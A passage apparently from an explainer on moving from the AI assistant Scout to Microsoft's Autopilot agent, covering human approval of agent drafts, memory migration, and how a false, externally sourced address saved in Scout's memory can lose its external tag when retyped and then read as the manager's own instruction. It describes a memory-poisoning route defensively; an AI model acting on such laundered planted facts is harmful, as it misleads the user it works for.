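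Autopilot also relies on people to check its work. A queue of forty drafts may save the manager an hour, but it encourages the hurried approvals that Microsoft's security testers warned about. Administrators can decide whether an Autopilot's actions are approved automatically. Turning off automatic approval keeps the human check in place, but it doesn't make anyone read more carefully.

### Moving memories from Scout

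Microsoft does not appear to have announced any way to move Scout's memories to Autopilot. The export button that A Guide to Cloud found in June may give the manager a file, but Autopilot has no documented way to import it. Otto will therefore probably start without Scout's saved memories, though it may find some of the same facts again in the manager's email and calendar.

The manager can move the useful ones by hand. "No meetings before ten" could go into the instructions for Otto, and perhaps into Copilot's saved memories, in case the two products share them. Autopilot also uses skills, but Microsoft hasn't confirmed that it accepts a SKILL.md file written for Scout.

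Copying a fact from Scout to Otto can hide where it came from. If Scout's panel still contains the false address for launch artwork, the address's external tag should make Scout ask before using it. But once the manager types the address into a message to Otto, it looks like the manager's own instruction. The manager should check any fact that came from outside before passing it on.

Copying also leaves the originals in place, so the manager should clear Scout's Memories panel before giving up the old app.
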